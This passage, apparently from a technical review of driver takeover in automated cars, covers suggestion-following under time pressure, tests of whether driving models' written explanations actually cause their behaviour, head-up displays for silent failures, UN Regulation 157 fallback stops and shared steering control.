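| Do not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

If the suggestion is correct with probability p, the value of a decision is

value = p × (rating if the suggestion is right) + (1 − p) × (rating if the opposite suggestion would have been right).

Suppose the car suggests there is no need to avoid anything, and its suggestions are right 60% of the time. Following the suggestion has an expected value of 0.6 × 2.77 + 0.4 × (−3.96) = 0.08. Overriding it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 5.57 = 2.38, so the driver should override. At 90% accuracy, following is worth 2.10 and overriding 0.78, so the driver should follow. Following becomes the better choice above about 79% accuracy. A suggestion to avoid something is worth following at any accuracy above about 21%.

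Because of this asymmetry, an all-clear has to be much more reliable than a warning before a driver should act on it. Participants heard a single accuracy figure for both, so they didn't learn how reliable the all-clear was, which is what they most needed to know.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues then compared people's decisions with the best decisions possible under the model. In one experiment, 54 people made choices about avoiding a collision, overtaking and selecting a route, with the car's stated accuracy set at 60%, 90% or 99%. They had no time limit and took about 3.5 seconds to decide. Their decisions scored 15.4% below the best possible. They followed the car more often as its stated accuracy rose, with most of the increase between 60% and 90%.

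Another experiment fixed accuracy at 90% and gave a further 54 people limited time. The shortfall was 24.4% with 2.5 seconds, 38.4% with 1.5 seconds and 48.8% with half a second. Under time pressure, they followed the car more in the collision task and chose the more cautious option more often in the other two. One participant reported having "no time to think but to press what I hear".

These times are measured from the end of the spoken suggestion. For the stopped van, hearing "Brake. Stopped van" and then thinking for 3.5 seconds takes 4.7 seconds, just inside the 4.9-second limit. The seven-word version takes the total to 6.3 seconds, which is too late. Real drivers might decide faster about an obvious obstacle than about an unseen car at a junction. They would also have to move their hands and feet, whereas these participants pressed a key at a desktop simulator and never saw the consequences.

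Finally, the researchers tried to improve decisions by sounding three beeps before suggestions only in the situations where people had done badly. The eight participants then reached 79.0% of the best possible score, compared with 40.5% when every suggestion had beeps and 29.0% when none did. The score without beeps was unusually low, since people with only half a second had reached about 51% in the earlier experiment. With only eight participants making 12 decisions each per condition, the real gain could be much smaller.

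Zhang, Hong and colleagues propose that a car could act without asking when it predicts the driver would comply. This saves the driver effort, but compliance is poor evidence that the car is right, particularly when a rushed driver follows whatever it suggests.

### How a car produces an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the car's behaviour, but it can still be wrong about the road. For example, if the car brakes because it has misclassified a bridge as a stopped lorry, the message "Braking for stopped lorry" is faithful even though there is no lorry. A driver who sees only a bridge can tell from this message what went wrong, which an unfaithful explanation would not reveal.

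Engineers can highlight the parts of the camera image that most affected the car's steering or braking. Software finds these parts by estimating how much the steering or braking would change if each part of the image changed slightly. To test the result, engineers can mask the highlighted area and, separately, an equally large area elsewhere. If the explanation is faithful, masking the highlighted area should change the car's behaviour more. Even a faithful explanation is ambiguous for a driver, because a highlight around a van shows that the van affected the car's behaviour but not whether the car has classed it as moving or stationary.

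Another approach bases explanations on recognised objects and explicit rules. For example, the car detects a stationary vehicle in its lane 180 metres ahead, a rule for stationary vehicles triggers a takeover request, and the message mentions the vehicle. This explanation is faithful if the rule controls the car. If one trained network steers while separate software labels the objects on a screen, nobody can be certain from the labels why the car steers as it does. Engineers can test the explanation by deleting the vehicle from the list of objects sent to the planner. If the car still brakes, something else was enough to cause the braking.

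Vision-language-action models take in camera images and text, write a description or a reason, and output a path for the car to follow. They can write an explanation for almost any scene, and it may sound convincing because they have learned from many examples of how people explain driving. But the path may depend on information the explanation doesn't mention, such as the car's recent speed or a navigation instruction.

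How a driving model's parts are connected affects what its written reasoning can show about its driving. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, left out a model called OmniDrive because the part that plans its path does not receive the reasoning it writes. OmniDrive's text therefore cannot cause its driving, though it could still describe the cause accurately, as a passenger's account might.

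### Testing an explanation by changing the scene

A designer can test a stated reason by removing the thing it cites:

1. Choose a scene in which the car brakes and cites, say, a pedestrian.
2. Erase the pedestrian from every camera image, with any shadow or reflection.
3. In another copy of the scene, erase an object of similar size that the explanation did not mention.
4. Run the software on the original and both copies, and compare the braking and the new explanations.

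If the explanation was faithful, the car should brake less when the pedestrian is edited out of the scene, but about as much when the other object is edited out. Comparing the two helps rule out that the car is reacting to the editing itself. The explanation for the scene without the pedestrian should also no longer refer to one.

Removing the stated cause from a scene can give a misleading result when the car has two sufficient reasons to act. A car approaching both a pedestrian and a red light should still stop after the pedestrian is removed, so an explanation that cited only the pedestrian was incomplete but not necessarily false. The tester therefore has to remove each cause separately and then both together. Adding a hazard tests for the opposite failure, in which a model gives good reasons in familiar scenes but does not respond to a new danger.

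For models that write sentences, researchers can also edit the text before the model plans its path, without changing the scene. If changing "nudge right" to "nudge left" has no effect, the path probably does not depend on that statement. This test is stricter than a driver needs, because a sentence can describe a decision accurately without having caused it. A driver wants to know whether the car is responding to the object cited in the explanation, and removing that object from the scene tests this more directly.

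### Whether driving models act on the reasons they state

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four models (AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo). They rewrote the stated decision, swapped in one from another scene, replaced the text with meaningless characters, or deleted it. Because a model may react to any change in wording, they also paraphrased the original text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the edits. They reported the remaining effect as a fraction of how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

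AutoVLA and ORION reacted mostly to whether there was any text. Deleting it or replacing it with filler moved their paths by an average of 15.65% of the camera effect, compared with 3.26% for changes in meaning. Telling ORION to do the opposite of what it had decided had no more effect than a paraphrase. The newer Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to meaning, by 14% to 19% of the camera effect. This response may be stronger than the percentages suggest, because a car that correctly swapped a nudge to the right for one to the left might move only a metre or two, while a car without cameras may drive off the road.

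The researchers also checked whether the models went in the direction they stated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and the older Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, both close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

The two tests therefore rank the models differently. AutoVLA's path nearly always matches its statement, yet changing the statement hardly affects the path. Both may come from the same instruction or image. A designer who checked only whether the statement and path agree would pass the model. Alpamayo-1.5's path depends more on its text but often seems to contradict it.

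Some of Alpamayo's contradictions may come from the test itself, which classified each path by the side its end point fell on. On a bend of 500-metre radius, a car that follows the road for 60 metres ends up about 3.6 metres to one side of its original heading, far more than a half-metre nudge. On a right-hand bend, the test could therefore count a car as going right even if it nudged left as its explanation stated. However, the effects of left and right bends should partly cancel out across many scenes, and the median end points for "left" and "right" differed by only one centimetre.

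Manalu and colleagues then erased the cited object in 425 cases across three of the models. The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the object, which is encouraging, but the path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning first cited a stopped truck as the reason for nudging right. With the truck erased, the reasoning changed to nudging left for another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. The researchers inspected the cases by eye and do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

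In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that is faithful. On 200 scenes, they compared two versions of Alpamayo, one of which had extra training by trial and error. This training often improved the path even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

Foutter and colleagues then trained their own planner to keep its explanations consistent. A second model, the critic, checked whether the description matched the scene, whether it supported the reason, whether the reason supported the stated manoeuvre, and whether the path carried out both the manoeuvre and the reason. On about 20,000 German scenes, 61.4% of the planner's outputs passed all these checks, compared with 43.4% for a version trained only for an accurate path. The planner's path error was about 4% higher. Foutter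 and colleagues say consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model can compute the path in some other way and still produce a consistent explanation.

They also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their planner gave both an appropriate path and a matching reason in 7.6% of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5, which they report as a 1.6-fold improvement. Their planner's path was appropriate in 31.8% of the scenes and its reasoning in 18.2%, so it often reacted to a hazard without giving it as the reason.

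One AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged these results. It had also labelled the critic's training data and generated the hazards in the test images, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. The consistency scores are therefore not independent, but they are usable because Gemini's labels agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Since none of the models had trained on AI-generated images, the researchers treat the hazard test as a rough indication and not a measure of driving ability.

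On this evidence, a carmaker should not present such sentences to a driver as the reason for the car's behaviour until it has tested that model. Each new version also needs testing, because two versions of Alpamayo with the same structure responded differently to the same edits.

### Whether explanations make driving safer

Explanations make driving safer only if they report the real cause of the car's behaviour and drivers take them in while there is still time to act. They must also improve the driver's understanding of the road, and that understanding must lead to better driving. Finally, the benefit must exceed the harm from explanations that distract or mislead.

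Research on driving models shows that generated explanations often don't give the real reason for the car's behaviour. True explanations are easier to produce from explicit rules, provided those rules control the car. Drivers can take in a few words in time, but Zhang, Hong and colleagues' results suggest that people weigh a suggestion poorly when they have less than about 3.5 seconds.

Some evidence suggests that the right information improves drivers' understanding. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that their displays improved takeovers by raising awareness. It is less certain that better understanding leads to better driving. When Liang and colleagues analysed data from TU Delft, they found that the quality of the manoeuvre depended more on spare capacity than on awareness. A long explanation might therefore help a driver react sooner but leave less capacity for steering well. Nobody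 has shown in ordinary traffic that giving drivers such information reduces crashes.

A false explanation may do more harm than a true one does good, because it can send the driver's attention to the wrong place. If a false explanation did five times as much harm as a true one did good, for example, explanations would have to be true more than five-sixths of the time to be helpful overall. The factor of five is invented, but a designer who plans to offer explanations should try to estimate the real one.

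These doubts are a reason to prefer designs that need less explaining. A car is easier to learn if it makes every urgent request with the same sound and a short phrase, always slowing down at the same time, than if it composes a new sentence each time. *From Black Box to Transparency* reports that trust built through education and training lasts better than trust built on explanations alone. A manufacturer could also remove a limit that is hard to explain. Ford could have told owners about its cruise control's 105 km/h cut-off or limited hands-free driving to lower speeds. The second option does not depend on drivers remembering the manual, but Ford would still have had to show that the car could stop for a stationary vehicle at those speeds.

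Simplicity has drawbacks too. A car that slows for everything it cannot identify will sometimes brake unnecessarily, which Ford's cut-off was meant to prevent. Engineers and crash investigators also need a detailed record of what the car detected and which part of the software acted, and they have time to read it.

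## Helping the driver notice failures the car has not noticed

In a silent failure, the car doesn't detect that anything is wrong, so it never issues a takeover request. It can instead show the driver, throughout the journey, what it has detected and where it plans to go. The driver can then compare the display with the road and spot errors the car has missed. Researchers mostly use an augmented-reality head-up display, which overlays this information on the driver's view through the windscreen, so that the driver can make the comparison without looking down.

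### A pedestrian with no marker

Suppose a Level 2 car is approaching a green light at 50 km/h when a pedestrian 60 metres ahead starts to cross. The display draws boxes around everything the car has detected and a green line along its planned path. It shows boxes around a parked van and two people on the pavement but not around the pedestrian who is crossing, and the green line runs straight through the pedestrian.

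The car will reach the pedestrian in 4.3 seconds, and the driver must start braking hard within 3.5 seconds to stop in time. Without the display, the driver may see the pedestrian just as early but can't tell whether the car has detected the pedestrian too. A car that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², wouldn't start braking until it was 32 metres away, so nothing seems wrong for the first 2 seconds. The driver then has only 1.5 seconds to realise that the car isn't braking and start braking instead. With the display, the driver can see for the full 3.5 seconds that the car hasn't detected the pedestrian.

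This advantage depends on how far ahead the path extends. Wang and colleagues drew it 3 to 5 seconds ahead in their experiment. At 50 km/h, a 5-second path is 69 metres long and reaches the pedestrian at once, but a 3-second path is only 42 metres long and gives the driver about 0.7 seconds more than no display. At 120 km/h, gentle braking for a stopped vehicle has to begin 5.6 seconds before impact, so the driver could notice that the car isn't braking before even a 5-second path reached the vehicle. On a motorway, a useful path might have to extend 8 seconds ahead, or 267 metres, which is further than many cars can reliably detect a stopped vehicle. A missing box at that distance may mean only that the vehicle is still out of range.

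Boxes and paths also expose different failures:

| Failure | Boxes | Planned path |
|---|---|---|
| The car misses a pedestrian | The pedestrian has no box | Runs through the pedestrian |
| The car detects a road worker holding a stop sign but plans to drive on | Look normal | Continues past the worker |
| The car takes a stationary lorry for a moving one | Look normal | Probably continues where it should stop |
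| The car plans a bend correctly but slides on ice | Look normal | Looks normal until the car leaves it |

The path line can reveal more kinds of failure than the object boxes, but a missing box shows the driver what the car has overlooked. Neither warns the driver early of a control failure. The display is faithful only if the boxes show the objects the planner is using and the line shows the path the car will actually follow.

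### Six silent failures and four displays

Wang and colleagues divided their 48 drivers into four groups of 12. One group had no display, one saw boxes around detected objects, one saw the planned path, and one saw both. Half of each group drove by day and half at night. The drivers were 23 to 42 years old and either owned a car with driving automation or were familiar with such systems.

Every driver rode around the same simulated town and met six silent failures. In three, the hazard was in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first: cross-traffic behind trees and fences at a junction, one pedestrian behind an advertising board, and another behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it such as the parked vehicle, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

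The boxes were blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for signs and traffic lights. A shaded area around the green path showed how much room the car had to brake or steer. The researchers had driven the route by hand in simulation software and played back the recording with the graphics added, so no real automation was driving. To simulate a failure, they left out the hazard's box, drew the path through the hazard, or did both, depending on the display, and the car never gave a warning.

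A takeover counted if the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. The simulation then paused, and the driver filled in questionnaires about situation awareness, trust and how safe they had felt.

### What the displays changed

Boxes around detected objects raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no display. When the display also showed the path, ratings were 0.45 points lower than with boxes alone and not significantly higher than with no display.

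The path affected trust most clearly, raising it by 15.5 points when shown alone and by 20.8 points when shown with boxes. Drivers rated their trust just after the car had failed to respond to a hazard, and their answers ranged from 0 to 91.

The display had no significant main effect on whether drivers took over, which they did in 186 of the 218 events analyzed (85%). But the odds of a takeover were about 15 times as high by day as at night, and about nine times as high for a hazard in plain view as for a hidden one.

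Even the successful takeovers often came late, with an average of 1.1 seconds left. At 50 km/h, a driver has to start braking hard at least 0.9 seconds before impact to stop in time. If the simulated car was going at about that speed, some takeovers counted as successes would have ended in a collision.

### The indirect effect through awareness

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the displays helped drivers take over by making them more aware. They base this on a path analysis, which splits a display's effect into an indirect effect through awareness and a direct effect that covers everything else. In their model, boxes raised awareness by 0.84 units, and each unit of awareness raised the tendency to take over by 0.51, so the indirect effect was 0.43 (0.84 × 0.51).

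| Display, compared with none | Indirect effect through awareness | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | about 0 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

All three indirect effects are statistically significant, but the direct effects are not. On this scale, an increase of 0.44 would raise a success rate of 80% to roughly 90%. For the planned path, though, the direct and indirect estimates cancel out. The path may have made drivers more aware but also more willing to let the car continue. The direct effect is too uncertain to establish this, but designers still should not count the indirect effect alone as a safety benefit.

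The indirect effect is also open to doubt because drivers rated their awareness after the event. Drivers who had just caught the car's mistake had more reason to feel aware than those who had missed it. Success may therefore have raised the awareness ratings, whereas the model assumes that awareness caused the success. Randomly assigning the displays does not rule this out, because the researchers could not also randomly assign awareness. They acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

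A physiological measure could have avoided this problem, and the researchers did record brain and muscle activity. Drivers who reported more awareness had weaker alpha waves over the parietal lobe, a pattern that usually accompanies visual attention. But the models in which displays affected these signals by changing drivers' awareness fitted the data poorly. The paper is also inconsistent about timing. According to its text, the alpha response came earlier in more aware drivers, but its results table indicates that it came later.

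### Missing events and expected failures

The lack of a significant main effect is weak evidence that the displays don't work. Wang and colleagues calculated that their experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display.

Forty-eight drivers with six failures each should have produced 288 events, but the summary of results covers only 218. Neither the paper's text nor its appendix explains the other 70, almost a quarter of the total. Some of the regressions report up to 239 degrees of freedom, which cannot exceed the number of observations, so they seem to include events that the summary leaves out. The true success rate could be anywhere from 65%, if drivers took over in none of the 70 missing events, to 89%, if they took over in all of them. The comparison between displays could also be biased if more events were missing from one group than from another.

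The drivers had reason to expect failures, because they had practised on one silent failure and then met another about every five minutes. An owner may drive for months without one, and people often miss hazards that they rarely meet, as in the study by Kosovicheva and colleagues. Drivers who expect failures may benefit more from a display than ordinary drivers would, because they keep checking it, or less, because they are already watching the road closely.

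The simulation paused at takeover, so the experiment also can't show whether drivers would then have stopped safely or swerved into another lane. The paper doesn't report how many needless takeovers each display caused, and a display that made drivers nervous enough to brake at every junction would have had a high success rate.

Wang and colleagues also found that drivers' awareness was 0.25 points lower at night, which fits the much lower rate of takeovers. The lower awareness contradicts the "night-time vigilance effect" they describe, in which drivers trust the car less in the dark and become more aware. Designers should therefore not assume that drivers make up for the dark by paying closer attention.

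### Earlier experiments on silent failures

*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler, 2022) provides stronger evidence in favour of displays. In the study, 52 participants supervised a partially automated car in a simulated city. The car malfunctioned twice without issuing a takeover request, once in controlling speed or distance and once in steering. Drivers with an augmented-reality head-up display took over sooner and crashed less often than those without it. They also looked less at the instrument panel and did not report a higher workload. Among drivers who avoided a crash, the display made no difference to how well they handled the car.

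This experiment probably had about 26 drivers per group, compared with 12 in Wang and colleagues' later study, and it counted crashes as well as takeovers. Either difference could explain why this experiment found a benefit and the later one found no significant benefit. But many drivers crashed even with the display, and Feierle and colleagues conclude that partially automated driving in cities needs a fallback.

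Other researchers have tested the planned path by itself. *Walking the Line*, an early description of such an experiment by Kyung Hun Jung's group at Kennesaw State University, explains that a car may crash without ever issuing a takeover request, but a driver who can see its route may notice in time. According to Wang and colleagues, *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield* (Jung, Labriola and Baek, 2023) found that projecting the path improved drivers' responses to silent failures. That is some evidence against giving too much weight to the path's zero total in the later experiment.

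None of these displays helps a driver who is looking elsewhere. Wang and colleagues cite *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo, Romano and colleagues, 2019), which studied silent failures of automated lane-keeping. Drivers doing a non-driving-related task (NDRT) responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more. A windscreen display therefore has to work alongside driver monitoring that keeps drivers' eyes on the road.

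### Showing the car's uncertainty

A car can also display how confident it is. If its confidence drops, but not enough to justify a takeover request, a gradual signal could prompt the driver to look more carefully. Wang and colleagues left confidence scores off their boxes to avoid overloading drivers.

In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber and colleagues (2024) tested such signals on 215 people in a driving simulator. Participants were the fallback drivers of a Level 3 car and watched entertaining videos while a head-up display showed the car's changing uncertainty about the situation. According to Seeing Machines' summary, *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026), the study aimed to find out how the designs affected drivers' gaze and how usable they were. Seeing Machines makes driver monitoring systems and employs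 two of the researchers. Gaze is worth measuring because a driver watching a video has to look up before noticing a hazard, but it doesn't show whether the driver would notice one that the car had missed.

A basic weakness of uncertainty displays is that the car may fail silently, missing a pedestrian while its confidence remains high. Koopman warns about this over-confidence. Worse, drivers may learn to relax whenever the display shows high confidence.

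Suppose that without the display drivers would catch 80% of silent failures. With it, they catch 95% of the failures in which confidence drops, because they look up, but only 60% of the others, because the display reassures them. If u is the share of silent failures in which confidence stays high, drivers catch

0.95(1 − u) + 0.60u

of them all. This falls below 80% when u is more than about 43%. The catch rates are invented, but a designer can estimate u by collecting the car's known misses and checking how confident it was at the time. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the display would do more good than harm.

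### Clutter and misplaced trust

Unlike a takeover request, boxes draw the driver's attention to objects the car has already detected, while the dangerous object is the one without a box. Drivers may also find it harder to notice a missing box than a warning that appears.

In a real car, missing boxes would often be harmless. Suppose a car passes 20 pedestrians a minute in a city and fails to mark 1% of them, nearly all on the pavement. The driver could see 12 unmarked pedestrians an hour. If a miss endangers someone once every 100 hours, there are about 1,200 harmless missing boxes for each dangerous one, and drivers will probably stop paying attention to them. Wang and colleagues controlled the graphics in their experiment and left out boxes to signal failures, so a missing box was probably a much better clue than it would be on the road.

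Marking fewer objects reduces clutter but can make a missing box ambiguous. The design in *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* puts boxes only around road users who are likely to contribute to a crash. If a pedestrian has no box, the car may have missed them or classified them as harmless. The designer can avoid this ambiguity by marking objects according to their position. If the car marks everything it detects within, say, two metres of its path, an unmarked person in that strip is a sign that the car has missed them, and people elsewhere on the pavement need no box.

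More broadly, a detailed, smoothly moving display may lead drivers to believe that the car detects everything. The trust results are consistent with this. Showing the planned path raised trust in a car that kept failing, and Feierle and colleagues' display raised trust too. Trust may have risen partly because the path made the car predictable, which is a benefit. But the added trust may also turn into overreliance, and neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether that happens over months of driving.

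Drivers can lower their trust in the automation when they have clear evidence of its errors. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 people 30 videos of takeover situations in which the system was 95%, 80% or 70% accurate. Participants quickly adjusted their trust ratings to the system's accuracy. But their behaviour still depended on whether they had initially trusted it too much or too little, so a driver may report less trust and keep relying on the car as before.

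Errors in what the car communicates can also make people underrate it. In *What did my car say?*, a simulated driving study of 232 people, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) found that mistakes in the car's explanations lowered passengers' ratings of its driving ability even though the driving was identical. Missing or flickering boxes could have a similar effect. For a Level 2 driver, some loss of trust would be useful if the boxes fail in the same places as the automation. If only the graphics are faulty, drivers learn to ignore them.

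### Choosing a display

For a Level 2 car in town, the evidence best supports drawing boxes around the objects the car has detected in or near its path. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, boxes alone produced the highest awareness and the most favourable estimate for takeovers. The designer can probably leave out signs, text labels and distant pedestrians. The display should box an object only if the car will respond to it, not whenever a sensor registers it. For example, a box around a stopped vehicle that Ford's cruise control was designed to ignore would falsely reassure the driver.

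The case for adding the planned path is less clear. The path can reveal planning failures that boxes miss, and Jung and colleagues' result is encouraging, but the path raised trust without clearly improving takeovers and seemed to compete with the boxes for attention. One compromise to test is a single bar across the road where the car plans to stop. A missing bar in front of a pedestrian would reveal the same failure as a path running through them, with less on the windscreen. On motorways, a path of 3 to 5 seconds is too short to help the driver much with a stopped vehicle.

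A low-confidence signal may be worth adding if tests on known failures that the car missed show that its confidence usually drops beforehand. The car should not also signal high confidence, such as with a green light, because that would encourage drivers to stop watching when the car may be about to fail without noticing.

In trials, designers should make failures rare, let the simulation continue after the takeover, and count crashes and needless takeovers for each display. They should also plan for drivers who miss the mismatch. The drivers in Wang and colleagues' study had practised and expected failures, yet they did not take over in about one in seven of the analysed events.

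## Planning for a driver who does not or cannot take over

Some drivers will not respond to a takeover request, however well the designer times it, because they have fainted, fallen asleep or frozen. The car then needs a fallback that works without them, usually a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it stops in its lane or on the shoulder. The designer also has to decide what the car should do if the driver responds badly, and who helps a car that has no driver.

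### From the request to the stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets out a step-by-step fallback for when the driver does not take over. It covers approval of systems that drive within a lane without the driver's input, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The version in force since January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h.

1. **Request.** Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the takeover request early enough that it could still stop in time if the driver never responded. For something unforeseen, such as roadworks, it issues the request on detection.
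2. **Continued driving.** The car keeps driving while the request stands. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it. Films and games on the car's own screens switch off.
3. **Stronger warnings.** The request begins with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. After 4 seconds at the latest, it must become more insistent and include a signal the driver can feel.
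4. **Minimal risk manoeuvre.** No sooner than 10 seconds after the request began, the car turns on its hazard lights and starts to stop. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², although it may brake harder for a moment to rouse the driver.
5. **After the stop.** The system switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car does not move again without manual input. The driver has to restart the car before using the system again.

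The driver can take over at any time before the car stops. A supplement adopted in 2025 dealt mainly with lane changes, and the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) mentions no change to these timings. Designers should check which regulation applies to their system, because GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt systems approved under a new, broader United Nations regulation on automated driving.

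At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in the 10 seconds between the takeover request and the manoeuvre, then another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². It stops 19 seconds and 524 metres after the request. Unless it slows down earlier, it has to issue the request at least 524 metres before a planned exit.

The 10-second wait does not apply when a collision is imminent. At that speed, a stopped vehicle 200 metres ahead is only 5.5 seconds away, so the car has to respond by itself. Under the regulation, the system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any operating speed. If braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision, the car must brake harder or steer around the obstacle. A driver who ignores the request should therefore be in no danger from an obstacle the car has detected. In a silent failure, though, the car may neither issue the request nor brake.

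The car may also have to drive for much longer than 19 seconds with nobody able to help. The regulation lets it treat the driver as available for up to 30 seconds after the last sign that they are, and then warn them for up to 15 seconds before it asks them to take over. If a manufacturer used all of this time and the driver fainted just after the last sign, a car at 130 km/h would travel at least 2.1 kilometres over at least 64 seconds before stopping. Waiting this long is reasonable only if the automation can handle whatever it meets. A Level 2 car that might miss a stopped vehicle should start slowing down much sooner.

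### Stopping in lane or reaching the shoulder

Stopping in lane is easier for the automation than pulling onto the shoulder, because the car only has to follow the lane and brake. But it leaves a stationary car in a motorway lane, like the ones both Ford drivers hit in 2024. The shoulder is usually safer, though the car may have to cross other lanes to reach it.

The regulation allows a system that can only stop in its lane to operate at up to 60 km/h. A faster system must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. The car should stop where the risk is lowest, which may still be its own lane if traffic is dense or a sensor has failed.

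Changing lanes gets harder as the car slows down. The car should aim not to make an approaching driver brake harder than 3.7 m/s². If its rear sensors detect nobody in an ordinary traffic lane, it must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond their range, at 160 km/h if the limit is 130. Suppose the car is moving towards a slower lane at speed v, and the other vehicle is closing on it at speed w. The gap it needs, allowing 0.4 seconds before the other driver brakes and half a second of the car's own travel as a margin, is

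gap = 0.4w + w²/(2 × 3.7) + 0.5v.

To change lanes, the car needs a gap of 87 metres at 80 km/h but 169 metres at 40 km/h, so it should move over while it is still travelling at close to the speed of the traffic. Another provision conflicts somewhat with this. It generally bars a lane change in the first 3 seconds of the manoeuvre unless the change is as safe as an ordinary one, the shoulder is about to end or a fault makes the change urgent. Braking at 4 m/s² for those 3 seconds slows a car from 130 to 87 km/h, so braking more gently at first may make the shoulder easier to reach.

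Stopping on the shoulder can also be dangerous. If the shoulder is too narrow for the whole car, the regulation lets the car stop across the lane marking. Other drivers also have to notice the stopped vehicle. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that American regulators have granted an exemption that lets operators of driverless trucks use cab-mounted warning beacons when a truck stops on the shoulder.

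After a collision, moving the car can be dangerous. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a Cruise robotaxi that struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, trapped her underneath and dragged her as it tried to pull over. The car had alerted Cruise's remote staff but did not wait for a reply. The NTSB describes a less serious collision in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car braked, struck a student at a school and stopped in its lane. A remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. A car that may have hit someone should stay where it is until a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath.

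### Faults that disable the fallback

The fault that makes a takeover necessary may also damage the equipment the car needs to stop safely. The table gives typical cases, although the details depend on how the car is built.

| Fault | What the car loses | What it may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| A rear sensor fails | A safe change of lane | Stop in its lane |
| All forward sensors fail | Any view of what is ahead | Brake at once along the path it last detected |
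| The steering motor fails | The ability to follow a bend or reach the shoulder | Brake, which is safe only if the road is fairly straight |
| The main brakes fail | A normal stop | Slow down with an electric motor or parking brake, and steer |
| The main computer or power supply fails | Possibly all of the above | Nothing, unless it has an independent backup |

When the forward sensors fail, the car should start braking at once rather than wait 10 seconds. From 130 km/h, it can then stop within 163 metres, on road that the sensors may have checked just before they failed. If it waits, it travels 524 metres before stopping, mostly over road they had not checked. The regulation therefore allows the manoeuvre to begin immediately after a severe failure, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure.

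It also accepts that after such a failure the system may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements, but the system should still aim to hand control safely back to the driver. In the worst failures, the car may therefore depend on the driver, even though the fallback was meant for when the driver does not take over. Duplicate steering, brakes and power, like those on General Motors' test cars, reduce this dependence if the duplicates do not share a part whose failure would disable both, such as a single battery powering two steering motors.

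### Sharing the steering wheel

In shared control, the car and the driver act on the steering or pedals at the same time. A motor turns the steering wheel towards the car's planned path, and the driver feels the force and can follow or resist it. This lets the driver sense what the car is about to do without looking at a display.

A simple way to blend the two inputs is

θ = (1 − α)θ_d + αθ_c,

where θ is the resulting steering angle, θ_d the angle the driver wants, θ_c the angle the automation wants, and α the automation's share of authority, from 0 to 1. Suppose that on a bend the automation wants 10 degrees and the driver 6. If α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 4 seconds, the wheel moves from 10 degrees to 8 after 2 seconds and to 6 after 4. An abrupt handover would move it by 4 degrees at once, and the driver would have to deal with the jolt.

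With a motor and a mechanical wheel, the blending can happen physically. If the motor pulls the wheel towards its angle like a spring of stiffness k_c, and the driver's arms pull towards theirs with stiffness k_d, the wheel settles where the forces balance. Ignoring the forces from the tyres, this gives

α = k_c/(k_c + k_d).

If the driver and the automation are equally stiff, each has half the authority. Drivers who tense their arms enough to double their stiffness, k_d, raise their share to two-thirds without pressing a button or knowing which mode the car is in.

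Blending the driver's and the car's inputs works badly when they have different plans. If the driver steers 20 degrees left to avoid an obstacle and the car steers 20 degrees right, either plan alone might work, but blending them with equal authority sends the car straight into the obstacle.

Experiments with shared control have found both benefits and conflict. In *Sharing Control with Haptics*, Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) had 42 people steer through bends in a simulator. With shared control, drivers reversed the direction of the wheel 16% less often than when steering alone, and their largest deviation from the intended path was 11% smaller. Automation alone reduced that deviation by 35%, so shared control kept the driver involved but was less accurate.

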